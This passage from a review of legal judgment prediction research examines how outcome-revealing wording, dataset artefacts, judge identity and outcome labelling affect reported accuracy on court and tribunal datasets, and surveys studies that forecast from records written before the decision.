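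The ruling adds both legal grounds and wording that only signals the outcome. The finding about when the restaurant moved out is a legal ground for the decision, even though it did not exist until the court decided. An example of the second kind is a stock phrase that a court uses only when a claim is about to fail. Both raise $S_{\text{facts}}$, but neither is available to a forecaster before the judgment.

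### Lay complaints and lists of evidence

Court staff write communicated cases in the court's own style, but most people who might want a forecast would start from their own words. In *Judges Are from Mars, Pro Se Litigants* (2020), Branting, Balhana and colleagues tried to predict outcomes from the text of 5,842 complaints about misconduct by lawyers that members of the public had sent to the bar association of a US state. The outcome was whether the association closed the complaint at intake, as it did in 55.65% of cases, or sent it on for investigation.

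They turned the complaints into phrase counts or topics and tried six learning algorithms. They measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

| Input | MCC | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the complaint | 0.023 | 0.521 |
| Other data about the complaint and the lawyer | 0.116 | 0.525 |
| Those data plus the text | 0.153 | 0.551 |
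| Staff's allegation codes | 0.376 | 0.695 |
| Allegation codes plus the text | 0.376 | 0.695 |

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the two outcomes, weighted by how common each outcome is, and a coin flip would score about 0.50. The complaint texts therefore helped the models very little. The allegation codes helped a good deal more. Intake staff assign these codes by reading the complaint and deciding which rules of professional conduct it involves.

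So a trained reader could get useful information from complaints when the models could not. Branting and colleagues also tried to predict the ten most common codes from the text, and only one code reached an MCC above 0.15. A model can therefore score low on an early document because it cannot extract information that is there, as well as because the document lacks that information or no longer gives away the outcome. These models relied on word counts, and a current language model would probably do better with a rambling complaint. The codes may also somewhat overstate what a reader can learn from the complaint alone, since staff at the same office assign them shortly before the decision and may already have a view of the complaint.

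The experiment is weaker evidence about courts. Nobody ruled on these complaints the way a judge rules on a claim, and there is no judge-written version of the same cases. Branting and colleagues conclude that judges' fact statements are a poor substitute for lay people's, but they are comparing their result with studies of other institutions.

Liu and colleagues get closer to a paired design. They had language models predict whether courts of first instance in 657 Chinese civil cases supported each of the plaintiff's claims fully, partly or not at all. Along with the claims, the models received one of three inputs: the list of evidence from both sides, the same list plus facts that the model had first predicted from it, or the facts that the court found. The second input imitates the order in which a judge works, finding the facts before applying the law. Accuracy for the four general-purpose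 models was as follows.

| Model | Evidence | Evidence and predicted facts | Court's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.67% | 51.47% | 55.77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.80% | 52.58% | 56.44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.09% | 48.10% | 49.45% |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.31% | 40.49% | 40.18% |
| Average | 46.72% | 48.16% | 50.46% |

The courts fully supported 631 of the 1,630 claims, so always answering "fully" would be right 38.7% of the time. Two smaller models specialised in law scored below that with every input.

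Liu and colleagues report that accuracy drops by 7.42% in relative terms, or 3.7 percentage points, without the court's facts. Predicting the facts first recovers 38.5% of the drop, or 1.4 points. The gain is small, about 13 claims for GPT-4o, but it is interesting because the predicted facts come only from the evidence list and the model itself. If the gain is real, part of the drop occurs because the model had not fully worked through the evidence, as with the lay complaints.

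The court's facts raised scores by an average of 2.3 points when the defendant had submitted evidence and 5.9 points when the defendant had submitted none. This counts against the idea that the court's facts help mainly by settling disputes, but the models may just have been bad at contested cases, where they averaged only 45.88% even with those facts. They also weighed evidence badly. When the researchers listed the defendant's evidence last instead of first, the share of cases in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted a total loss for the plaintiff rose from 1.84% to 18.40%.

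The "before" version in this study also comes from documents written after the decision. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the claims and evidence from the published judgments, so the judge had already summarised them. The measured drop could be too small if these summaries hint at the result, or too large if they omit details that the parties had. Liu and colleagues mention the second possibility.

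For the European court in 2018 and 2019, the corresponding drop in accuracy was between 10 and 29 points, depending on the model. Part of the contrast may come from how the models were trained. Liu and colleagues only prompted their models, which could use the content of the court's facts but could not learn which phrases go with which result in that court. The European models learned from more than a thousand labelled examples of the court's own writing. Learned cues would produce a large gap for trained models and a small one for prompted models. But the courts, languages and labels also differ, and the prompted models may have gained little from better facts because they applied the law poorly. Watson and colleagues tested for such cues more directly by keeping the judges' accounts and removing the wording that gives away the result.

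## Outcome-revealing wording and other shortcuts

If a summary of the drain case contained the sentence "the unfair dismissal claim succeeded", a model could predict the outcome just by finding those words. This is explicit leakage, because the input states the result. Implicit leakage is wording that reports a finding from which the result follows, such as "the respondent failed to establish a fair reason". That sentence doesn't state who won, but before the ruling it could only have been one side's argument.

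Some cues exist before the decision but are not legal grounds for it. The European Court of Human Rights may find against some states more often than others, and one judge may be more generous than another, but no legal rule makes the name of the state or the judge a reason to decide either way.

| Cue | Example | Available before the decision? | Legal ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit leakage | "the claim succeeded" | No | No |
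| Implicit leakage | "failed to establish" | No | It may report one |
| Identity | The respondent state, the judge | The state yes, the judge sometimes | No |

Implicit leakage can be hard for an outsider to notice. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) gives an example from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases. The court usually introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it is about to reject the appeal, and with "alors que" when it is about to overturn the ruling below. Zambrano suspects that cues like these explain why Sulea and colleagues (2017) reported accuracies of 97% to 98.6% on 126,000 of the court's rulings.

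Explicit leakage is easier to detect, and the simplest check needs no model. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses a keyword scan that looks for the names of the possible answers in the first 1,500 characters of a text and otherwise gives the most common answer. Most of the tasks were clerical, such as naming the form of a Dutch court document. On that task, the scan scored 96% against a majority baseline of 50%. The one judgment prediction task gave models the facts of a French case, usually from the Cour de cassation, with the ruling removed, and had them choose among seven outcomes. The scan scored 32%, the same as the majority baseline, and seven of the language models scored between 30% and 41%. Nobody had trained these models on the court's rulings, so the gap between their scores and the earlier 97% has several possible causes, but it is what one would expect if drafting formulas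 had produced the earlier scores.

Removing explicit leakage is harder than finding it, because courts write the same thing in many ways. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) addresses a related task, predicting which provisions of law a case involves. It reports that some inputs, in an Indian dataset and in one based on the European court, contained the answer. Article numbers could not be reliably picked out from other numbers, so the paper masks every number in the text. This stops the leak but also removes every date, age and sum of money, which some cases depend on.

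### A search for leakage in tribunal claims

Watson and colleagues looked for both implicit and explicit leakage in 33,158 claims from 13,253 Employment Tribunal judgments. The input for each claim combined a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", with a case summary from Xie and colleagues, who had already tried to keep outcomes out of the summaries by prompting the language model to omit them.

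The training set consists of 32,030 claims that a language model labelled as win, loss or other from the judgments. A human expert with the full judgments labelled the remaining 1,128 claims, which formed the test set. The team kept all claims from one judgment on the same side of the split so that no model was tested on facts from its training data.

Two law PhD students who specialise in employment law then predicted the outcome of each test claim from the same short texts as the models, and marked any claim whose text gave the result away. At least one student marked each of 289 claims (25.6%), so the instruction to leave out the outcome had often failed. The true share may be higher, because the guidelines asked whether the text explicitly revealed the outcome, as in "the claim for unfair dismissal was struck out". A summary that only hinted at the result could therefore be among the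 839 "clean" claims.

The trained models scored higher on the marked claims than on the clean ones, except for a classifier that used single words, which scored 0.01 lower. Watson and colleagues put the exception down to leakage usually taking several words, as in "was unfairly dismissed". The other models' higher scores support their suspicion but do not measure leakage precisely, because the marked and clean groups contain different claims. The marked claims may have been easier for other reasons or had a different mix of wins and losses.

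### Three experiments with 200 phrases

Watson and colleagues had DeepSeek sort the 5,000 three-word phrases in their best word-count classifier into explicit leakage, implicit leakage and no leakage of the outcome, without showing it the classifier's weights or the case outcomes. It classed 200 of them (4%) as explicit or implicit leakage, including "claimant failed to", "respondents failed to" and "sought to amend". The classifier gave large weights to these 200 phrases more often than to the others.

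They then ran three experiments with the list:

- They trained a classifier on the 200 phrases alone, to find out whether leakage is enough to predict outcomes.
- They took the original classifier and removed the 200 phrases from the test claims, to find out how much it depends on them.
- They removed the phrases before training and trained the classifier again, to find out whether other wording can replace them.

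The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Always answering "loss" would score about 22.

| System | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Full classifier | 62.27 |
| The 200 leakage phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Phrases masked at test | 60.85 |
| Phrases masked before training | 61.62 |
| DeepSeek, prompted with five solved examples | about 54 |
| Law PhD students | about 51 |
| DeepSeek, prompted without examples | about 47 |

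A classifier using only the 200 phrases closes about 85% of the gap between the always-"loss" score and the full score. Removing the phrases at test lowers macro-F1 by only 1.42 points, or 0.65 if the classifier is retrained without them. These results are compatible if many phrases carry the same information. A summary that contains "claimant failed to" probably has other wording that points to a loss, which the retrained classifier can use instead. Both drops are also small for a test set of 1,128 claims. If macro-F1 worked like accuracy, 0.65 points would be about seven claims.

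A classifier using only 200 suspicious phrases beat the students, two trained lawyers, but it had learned from 32,030 labelled claims. The students had no such training, so they could not know how often each type of claim succeeds in published judgments. DeepSeek was also at this disadvantage when given no examples, and five solved cases raised its score by about seven points. The trained classifiers' advantage probably comes from patterns in this particular body of judgments, which can include useful base rates and habits of judicial phrasing. Watson and colleagues say the result is not evidence of better legal reasoning.

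### What survives the masking

Watson and colleagues conclude from the score of 61.62 that models can still extract "genuine legal signals" once the shortcuts are gone. The result counts against the view that these models learn only leakage, but it depends on how good the list of phrases is and on what the remaining text contains.

To check the list, a law professor and a PhD candidate independently judged 30 phrases, ten from each of DeepSeek's three groups. They agreed with each other on whether a phrase was leakage for 22 of the 30 phrases (73%). DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. These figures are weak because DeepSeek had classed 20 of the 30 as leakage, so a reviewer who answered "leakage" every time would also have agreed with it on 67%.

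Watson and colleagues reply that the experiments need a list that covers most of the strong cues, not a perfectly precise one. This is reasonable, but the check tested coverage least. Only ten of the 30 phrases checked came from the 4,800 that DeepSeek had labelled clean. If just one of those ten were leakage, the same rate across the whole group would mean about 480 missed phrases, more than twice the length of the list.

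Some phrases on the list may not be leakage. "Unauthorised deduction from", which pushed the classifier towards "win", is nearly always followed by "wages". The full phrase names a type of claim that a worker can write on the claim form before any judge is involved. If such claims often succeed, a forecaster may legitimately use that. "Sought to amend" describes a step a party took during the case, possibly before the decision. "Respondents failed to" is ambiguous, because an employer's failure to pay may be the worker's allegation or the judge's finding.

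Harmless phrases on the list make the score of 56.07 too high as a measure of what a classifier can do with leakage alone. Missed phrases make 61.62 too high as a measure of performance without leakage, because the "clean" classifier could still use them. Three-word phrases also overlap. "The claimant failed to establish" contains "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to establish", and deleting one leaves most of the message in place unless the list includes the others too.

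In a related experiment, Ovcharov masked the names of the possible answers in the six tasks where the keyword scan had beaten the majority baseline, and tested nine language models on the same documents before and after. Most models lost accuracy, and one fell from 100% to 52% at identifying the form of Dutch documents. Claude Sonnet 5 lost almost nothing on that task and at most 4.2 points on any of the six. With the names masked, it must have inferred the answers from something else in the documents, such as their layout or typical wording. A high score after masking may therefore mean only that the model can reconstruct what the researcher removed. Watson and colleagues ran their masking experiments on a word-count classifier, and a stronger model might recover more of what they masked.

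Removing phrases cannot undo the judge's selection of facts. The experiments also used short summaries that were meant to omit the result, so they show little about how much leakage would matter in a full judgment. The safest conclusion is that a classifier does about as well without the 200 phrases that DeepSeek rated most suspicious. Watson and colleagues have better evidence that useful "predictive signal" remains than that this signal is legal.

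### Distracting cues at the European court

Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) had earlier tried a different approach in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, asking a lawyer to help find the shortcuts. The task was to predict whether the court found any violation, using a dataset of about 11,000 facts sections. One shortcut came from how the dataset's builders defined "no violation". Of the 3,549 training cases with that label, 2,608 were inadmissible complaints, and the court drafts its decisions on those differently.

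An inadmissibility decision usually opens its facts with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. A full judgment puts that information in a separate procedure section, which the dataset leaves out. As a result, the word "represented" appeared in 68% of the "no violation" texts and only 17% of the "violation" texts. Paragraph numbers also revealed the label, because the facts in a full judgment begin after the procedure section. The first paragraph number averaged 6.1 in the "violation" texts and 1.8 in the "no violation" texts. The "violation" texts were also longer, averaging 55 sentences against 35.

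Cues like these could also have helped the models in the 2021 comparison. They are an unusual kind of leakage, because the wording helps only a model that has learned how this dataset was put together and gives a human reader no clue about who won.

To find more of them, Santosh and colleagues trained very small decision trees, which sort cases by whether particular words are present. They noted the words the trees used, deleted them, trained new trees on what was left, and repeated this several times. The expert, a co-author who specialises in the court's law, then sorted the words into legally relevant and irrelevant. For the violation task, her irrelevant words included "represented", "national", "lawyer" and "mr". This took much less time than marking up whole cases would have.

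The next step was to stop the neural network from using these cues. The network has a part $F$ that turns the text $x$ into a list of numbers and a classifier $C$ that predicts the outcome $y_c$ from them. Santosh and colleagues added further small networks $D_k$, each of which tries to work out one distracting attribute $y_k$ from the same numbers, such as the respondent state, the length of the text or the presence of a listed word. Each $D_k$ learns to guess as well as it can. Meanwhile $F$ and $C$ learn to minimise

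$$L\big(C(F(x)),\,y_c\big)-\sum_k \lambda_k\,L\big(D_k(F(x)),\,y_k\big),$$

where $L$ measures error and $\lambda_k$ sets how much weight each attribute gets. The minus sign rewards $F$ for making the guesses of $D_k$ worse. If this adversarial training works, the numbers still help to predict the outcome but reveal little about the state or the length.

They measured the macro-F1 of the predictions and the model's agreement with the expert. To measure agreement, they had the expert read 50 facts sections and mark the paragraphs that pointed to a violation. If she marked six paragraphs, they took the six that had influenced the model most and counted how many were the same. The table also has results for a harder task, naming the articles that the court found violated, on a dataset with no inadmissible cases. An expert had marked the passages for that dataset in an earlier project.

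| Model | Any violation: macro-F1 | Any violation: agreement | Articles violated: macro-F1 | Articles violated: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of paragraphs | | 28.2% | | 36.7% |
| Original model | 81.2 | 29.7% | 58.8 | 40.1% |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 82.7 | 31.5% | 58.4 | 41.9% |
| State, length and words also suppressed | 81.5 | 34.5% | 58.1 | 46.0% |

The original model agreed with the expert about as often as randomly chosen paragraphs did, yet its macro-F1 was 81.2. When the team removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases only, the score fell to 51.2, about what a coin flip would score. When the model was trained without the numbers, it scored 82.7. Watson and colleagues found the same pattern on a much smaller scale, with scores that fell when the cue was removed at test and recovered when the model was trained without it.

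Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a violation case could also flip the prediction. The adversarial training meant to address this barely changed the scores. Agreement with the expert improved, but only to 34.5% on the violation task, about six points above chance. With samples of 50 cases, each agreement figure has a standard error of around three points.

Here too the model's score survived the removal of the known shortcuts, but the paragraphs that mattered most to the model were still mostly not the ones a specialist had marked. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the model had partly switched to other misleading cues that their method could not find. The mismatch may also reflect the limits of the comparison, because another expert could reasonably have marked different paragraphs, and methods for finding out which paragraphs influenced a neural network are disputed.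 Still, the experiment gives no positive reason to think that the surviving score came from the law.

Suppressing the respondent state lowered macro-F1 by only one to two points on the two tasks in the table. Information about the state seems to have helped these models a little, though some of its effect may come through other facts. For example, prison overcrowding is a recurring complaint against particular countries, but it is a legal ground whichever country the applicant is in.

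### The judge as a predictor

A 2020 experiment predicted the European court's decisions with 65% accuracy from judges' surnames alone, but it did not examine how individual judges decide. Zambrano tried to do so with 18,937 French appeal court rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate. The courts chose the mother in 67% of rulings, the father in 22% and shared residence in about 10%. French law lists factors for judges to consider but does not rank them, so individual judges have plenty of room to differ.

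Zambrano trained a separate "specialist" model on the rulings of each of the 13 presiding judges who had made more than 300 rulings, and a "generalist" on the 11,975 rulings of all the other judges. The specialists reached a macro-F1 of up to 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the generalist.

Those two numbers come from different algorithms tested on different cases. The 92.85% is a specialist's score on 63 test rulings by one judge, 60 of which it got right. The 82.63% is the generalist's score on 2,376 rulings by other judges. In a second run, with a slightly different mix of outcomes in the training data, the same kind of specialist got 57 of the 63 right and scored 86.54%. The generalist scored 88.59% on those same 63 rulings.

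Zambrano also made the fairer comparison, testing specialist and generalist on the same judge's rulings with three algorithms. The specialists won 31 of the 39 comparisons. This is better evidence, but each ruling concerns one child, and the 18,937 rulings come from only 10,306 cases. Siblings will often have nearly identical facts and the same outcome. The study set aside a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing, and Zambrano does not mention keeping siblings in the same set. If one sibling was in the training set and another in the test set, the specialist had often trained on nearly the same facts and outcome, while the generalist had not. That could produce a specialist advantage even if all judges decided alike.

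Some models also did surprisingly well on other judges' rulings. A model trained on the rulings of a judge in Besançon scored 92.14% on those of a judge in Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, while the model trained on the Réunion judge's own rulings scored 84.68%. Each judge sat in one or two cities during a certain period, so a "judge effect" might partly reflect the place or the years.

The language model Llama 3.3 extracted the input from the published appeal rulings. The input covered what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted, any history of abuse or neglect, whether each parent was fit to care for the child, and practical matters such as work and housing. Zambrano argues that a user could realistically have such facts before the decision, and cites Medvedeva and McBride's criticism as a reason for the design. But parental fitness is often what the judge has to decide, and Zambrano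 says these rulings mix facts, reasoning and the judge's opinions in one narrative. Zambrano checked the extracted outcomes against 500 rulings labelled by hand, but did not check the extracted facts. By the definitions used for the drain case, the task is case outcome classification.

In the study's favour, the features most likely to contain the judge's own view contributed very little. When Zambrano removed all the features about the parents' behaviour, including fitness, one generalist model's score went from 0.79 to 0.80. Without the parents' requests and the child's wishes, it fell to 0.61. The requests exist before the ruling, although Llama took them from the judge's account of them. They also matter legally, because a French civil court may not go beyond what the parties ask for.

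French law makes it a crime to reuse judges' names to analyse or predict how they decide, with penalties of up to five years in prison. Zambrano replaced the names with pseudonyms to comply.

The evidence that the judge matters is stronger for US immigration courts. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) reports that the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, found judges more likely to grant asylum if they were women or had served for more than three and a half years. Zambrano also describes a 2025 study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta, whose model reached an F1 of 89.8% on asylum decisions. The score rose to 93.8% when they kept only the cases of six judges, three who usually granted asylum and three who rarely or never did. The judge's identity and the hearing date predicted the result better than the applicant's credibility or the grounds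 for persecution.

But the same study found that judges who rarely granted asylum heard a disproportionate share of cases from vulnerable applicants, such as minors. The judge's name is therefore also correlated with the type of applicant, so some of its predictive value may come from differences between the applicants' cases.

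## How claims and outcome labels change the task

Even if a researcher removed every giveaway phrase from the drain case, the remaining text would not determine the correct prediction, because the outcome also depends on what the manager claimed. If he had claimed only his notice pay, he would have lost. Many datasets include the facts of a case but not the claims.

A model given only the facts has to work out which claims the manager or his lawyer would have brought and whether each one succeeded. A model that also receives the list of claims does not have to guess them, but if the dataset has one label per case, it still has to merge several results into one. A model given the facts and a single claim only has to decide whether that claim succeeds. This is closest to the judge's task, since the tribunal considered the manager's two claims separately and applied a different rule to each.

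### A zero with two meanings

Researchers who work on the European Court of Human Rights often use the facts-only version of the task. The model receives the facts section and outputs a 1 for each Convention article it predicts the court will find violated, and a 0 for every other article. Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022), in *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, pointed out that the 0 is ambiguous because it can mean either that the court rejected a complaint under that article or that nobody raised the article.

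Take an invented prisoner who complains about his overcrowded cell (Article 3), the length of his trial (Article 6) and guards who opened his letters (Article 8). The court agrees about the cell and rejects the other two complaints. Over the 14 articles in the main dataset of Valvoda and colleagues, his case looks like this:

| Article | Raised? | Court's decision | Usual label | Three-way label |
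|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | Violation | 1 | Violation |
| 6 | Yes | No violation | 0 | Rejected |
| 8 | Yes | No violation | 0 | Rejected |
| The other 11 | No | None | 0 | Not raised |

A second prisoner who complained only about his cell, and won, would get the same usual label, although he lost no claims. A model that predicts "Article 3" is scored as fully correct in both cases without having to recognise that the first prisoner lost a claim.

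The ambiguity also affects probabilities. Valvoda and colleagues assume that the court never finds a violation of an article that nobody raised. For any one article and a set of facts $f$, it follows that

$$P(\text{violation}\mid f)=P(\text{raised}\mid f)\times P(\text{violation}\mid \text{raised}, f).$$

Suppose a model predicts a 27% chance that a court will find an Article 8 violation in a prisoner's case. The prisoner might be 90% likely to raise the article and 30% likely to win if he does, which makes the chance of a rejected complaint 63%. Or he might be 30% likely to raise it and 90% likely to win if he does, which makes that chance 3%. A prisoner who has already raised the complaint needs to know which situation he is in, and he can't work that out from the 27% alone.

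Valvoda and colleagues extracted the full set of claims from the court's database. Of their 1,034 test cases, 560 contained at least one rejected claim, so defeats are common even though the usual label ignores them. They then compared four designs, each built on three different transformers that receive only the facts:

- the standard design, with one classifier for violations and a separate one for rejected claims;
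- a shared network that learns both tasks but treats them as unrelated;
- a joint model that chooses between "violation", "rejected" and "not raised" for each article;
- a claim-outcome model that estimates the two probabilities on the right of the formula and multiplies them.

Each table cell gives the best F1 score among the three transformers, on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores pool all decisions across articles, so common articles count for more.

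| Design | Violations | Rejected claims |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.06 | 10.09 |
| Shared network | 76.73 | 12.90 |
| Joint model | 77.15 | 21.93 |
| Claim-outcome model | 74.90 | 24.01 |

Random guessing scores 11.12 on rejected claims, and the standard design scored lower. Its scores on violations and rejected claims slightly overstate its performance because they come from different transformers. The transformer that scored 75.06 on violations scored only 6.62 on rejected claims. The joint model scored about two points higher on violations than the standard design, but only 0.4 higher than the shared network. The claim-outcome model more than doubled the standard design's score on rejected claims, but its score was still only about a third of the score for violations.

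A shortage of examples does not seem to explain the models' trouble with rejected claims. For Article 13, the dataset has 1,197 rejected claims and 1,031 successful ones, yet only the two new designs correctly identified any rejections. Valvoda and colleagues suspect that winning cases resemble one another, while a losing case usually fails because it differs in some particular way from an earlier winner. They think their best model does better because claims and violations are both fairly easy to predict, and a rejection is a claim without a violation, not because the model has learned any law.

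One of their examples is *Wetjen and Others v Germany*, in which the state took children away from parents who caned them, and the court found no violation of the right to family life (Article 8). The training data included an earlier case in which Germany had stopped a divorced father from seeing his daughter, also without a violation. For a classifier trained only on violations, that earlier case is labelled 0 for Article 8, as if it had nothing to do with family life. The best standard classifiers got *Wetjen* wrong and the best claim-outcome model got it right. This is a single case, but it illustrates the information lost by labelling cases this way.

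Valvoda and colleagues deliberately left the claims out of the input. They argue that lawyers produce the claims, so only the facts are available before a legal expert becomes involved. This makes sense for someone who has not yet seen a lawyer. But the "facts" in their data are the court's own account, written long after the applicant raised the claims, so the claims are the safer input for a forecast. *ClaimGen-CN* (2025) makes the lawyer's step a separate task, in which a model writes the plaintiff's claims from the plaintiff's version of the facts. Both the claims and the plaintiff's version of the facts come from published Chinese judgments.

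### Several claims under one label

Xie and colleagues included the claims in CLC-UKET, their employment tribunal benchmark, but gave each case a single label. Claimants lost 618 of the 1,371 test cases, won 437 and partly won 305, and 11 ended in some other way. Two PhD candidates specialising in UK employment law predicted the outcomes from the same facts and claims as the models.

The next table gives accuracy, F1 for the three main outcomes, and two F1 averages. Xie and colleagues report the weighted F1, and the macro-F1 is calculated here from their scores for all four outcomes.

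| Predictor | Accuracy | Wins | Loses | Partly wins | Weighted F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law experts | 69.3% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 62.4% | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4, two similar cases in the prompt | 54.0% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 44.6% | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Always "loses" | 45.1% | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

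The experts beat every model on both weighted F1 and macro-F1, though they agreed with each other only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). T5 had the best weighted F1 of the models, but it recognised only about 20 of the 305 partial wins. GPT-4 recognised about 165, more than the experts' average of 92, and beat T5 on macro-F1. Macro-F1 also has a drawback here, since a quarter of it depends on the 11 "other" cases, none of which the experts identified.

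In Watson and colleagues' claim-level study of the same tribunal, trained classifiers beat the law students. The scoring may explain part of the reversal, because that study used macro-F1 and "other" made up 11.7% of its claims, compared with less than 1% of the cases here.

Xie and colleagues also rescored the predictions with "wins" and "partly wins" merged. The experts' accuracy rose from 69.3% to 81.2%, so more than a third of their errors were confusions between a full and a partial win. These errors are understandable, because "partly wins" covers very different results. Under the annotation guidelines, it applies both to a worker who asks for £100 in damages and gets £50 and to one who wins a wage claim but loses a separate claim for damages.

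In the drain case, suppose a model predicted that the unfair dismissal claim would fail and the notice claim would succeed. It would be wrong about both claims but would still output the correct label, "partly wins". The manager also could not have learned from that label which claim to drop.

The label also depends on how many claims a worker brings. Suppose, for simplicity, that each claim is either won or lost outright and has a 40% chance of success, independent of the others. A worker with one claim can never partly win. The chance of partly winning is 48% with two claims and about 91% with five. A model could therefore predict "partly wins" quite well by counting claims, without assessing their merits.

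Separate labels for each claim solve these problems, but not when a tribunal decides a dispute in stages. A worker may first win a judgment that she is disabled and later lose her claim for disability discrimination. If the dataset includes only the earlier judgment, it records a win. Xie and colleagues list this as a likely source of errors, because neither the models nor the experts could always distinguish final judgments from earlier ones.

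### Whether the claim text gives away the result

GPT-4 extracted the claims, outcome and reasons in CLC-UKET in a single response. Watson and colleagues say the prompt was designed to keep the outcome out of the facts, but the version Xie and colleagues published contains no such instruction.

Their two published examples suggest that the facts can hint at the outcome even when the claims do not. In one, the claim text is only that the claimant "presented a claim for a redundancy payment". The facts include his age, his eight complete years of service and his weekly pay of £496, the figures needed to calculate a redundancy payment. A judge has more reason to set these out if the claim is going to succeed, as this one did. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that judges' wording may hint at the result.

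The claim descriptions that Watson and colleagues extracted are even shorter, with a median of four tokens, so they have little room for a verdict. They do give the type of claim, which a forecaster would also know. Neither team reports a classifier trained on the claim texts alone, which would have shown how much those texts contribute.

Longer claim texts carry more risk of revealing the outcome. The French formulas discussed in the previous section, which seem to signal whether an appeal will fail, introduce the appellant's own argument. *A Grammar of French Civil Cassation* (Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues, 2026) pairs 121,536 grounds of appeal to the French Court of Cassation with the court's answer to each. This is unusually fine-grained material for outcome prediction, but anyone using the grounds as input would first have to check them for such formulas.

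A judge can also improve a claim without revealing the result. In the drain case, the manager clarified only at the hearing which kind of dismissal he was claiming, and a claim extracted from the judgment would include that detail. Some of the legal work is therefore done before the model receives the text.

### Claim-level data from 2025 and 2026

*AppealCase* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) matches 10,000 Chinese civil judgments with the appeal judgments that followed. For each of 26,143 claims, a model receives the facts from both courts, the appeal request and the claim, and predicts whether the appeal court supported the claim fully, partly or not at all. The best of 20 language models, Doubao-1.5-pro, scored a macro-F1 of 70.62, and more than half of the models scored below 60.

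Those scores are hard to interpret as legal judgment, because the appeal court's account of the facts usually summarises the first court's decision, which a model can copy. The appeal court upheld that decision in half of the cases, so copying would get roughly half of the claims right, and more if some claims in the reversed cases kept their original result. Copying does not help a model predict the reasons for a reversal, and on that task the best prompted model scored only 57.40, even when given the appeal court's facts.

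*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on 432 Chinese civil judgments. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash turned each judgment into a conversation between a client and a lawyer, and legal experts corrected the conversations. Models then predicted whether the court supported, partially supported or dismissed each of the client's claims. The three outcomes were about equally common. The score is quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with the court and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalizes confusing "supported" with "dismissed" four times as heavily as confusing either with "partially supported".

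| Model | Key facts missing | Up to three rounds of questions | Complete facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Every model had the claims in all three conditions, so the differences come from the facts. The court's reasoning depended on the missing details, which makes the drop larger than if details had been omitted at random. But ordinary clients do leave such details out. In a pilot study, students without legal training who described a case from memory included 68.1% of the key details, compared with 86.6% for law students. Because the conversations draw on facts that the court had established, the task is still case outcome classification, though it looks like a forecast for a client.

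Some recent work still uses a single label for a whole case. In *ChJGBench*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2026) had nine language models write the reasoning and ruling for Chinese cases from the court's findings of fact. For civil cases, they gave all the plaintiff's claims together one label, "upheld", "partially upheld" or "rejected", and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored a macro-F1 of 0.828. If the court upheld only one of two claims, a draft ruling that upheld only the other would still count as correct on this measure, although a separate score for the sums awarded might catch the mistake.

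In *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026), five models estimate the chance that the court in a Japanese tort case will accept each claim, including the defendant's. Another classifier then uses these estimates to predict the verdict. The three trained models reach an F1 of about 0.69 on individual claims.

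These scores all average over the possible outcomes, so they do not show whether current models still have the weakness that Valvoda and colleagues found on rejected claims.

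## Forecasts from court records that predate the decision

Even the datasets that carefully separate claims from outcomes mostly take their text from judgments, but a forecaster has only what was in the case file before the court ruled. By August 2023, only about a dozen teams had tested models on such pre-ruling records, and two larger or more modern attempts followed in 2026.

### Four earlier attempts

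The US Supreme Court suits forecasters because it has only nine judges and publishes how each of them votes. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) describes a contest to predict the outcomes of the court's 2002 term. A model with six variables, such as the lower court a case came from and the type of petitioner, got about 75% of the outcomes right, while legal experts answering individually got 59%. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) tested a model on nearly two centuries of decisions, always training it on terms earlier than the one it had to predict. It got 72% of the justices' votes and 70% of the outcomes right, but its variables included the date of the decision, which is not known until the court decides.

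In *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to predict whether plaintiffs would win or lose US class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone harmed in the same way. The training data were about 10,800 of the complaints that open these cases. The models were right 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 51% for always answering "lose". On a sample of 200 cases, legal experts and final-year law students were right 53% of the time and one of the models was right 63% of the time.

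Semo and colleagues counted every settlement as a win and every uncontested dismissal as a loss, and together these make up 91% of the cases. The models therefore learned mainly to tell class actions that settle from those dismissed without opposition. This distinction is useful, but it rarely reflects a court's decision on a disputed point. The team also mixed cases from different years across the training and test sets.

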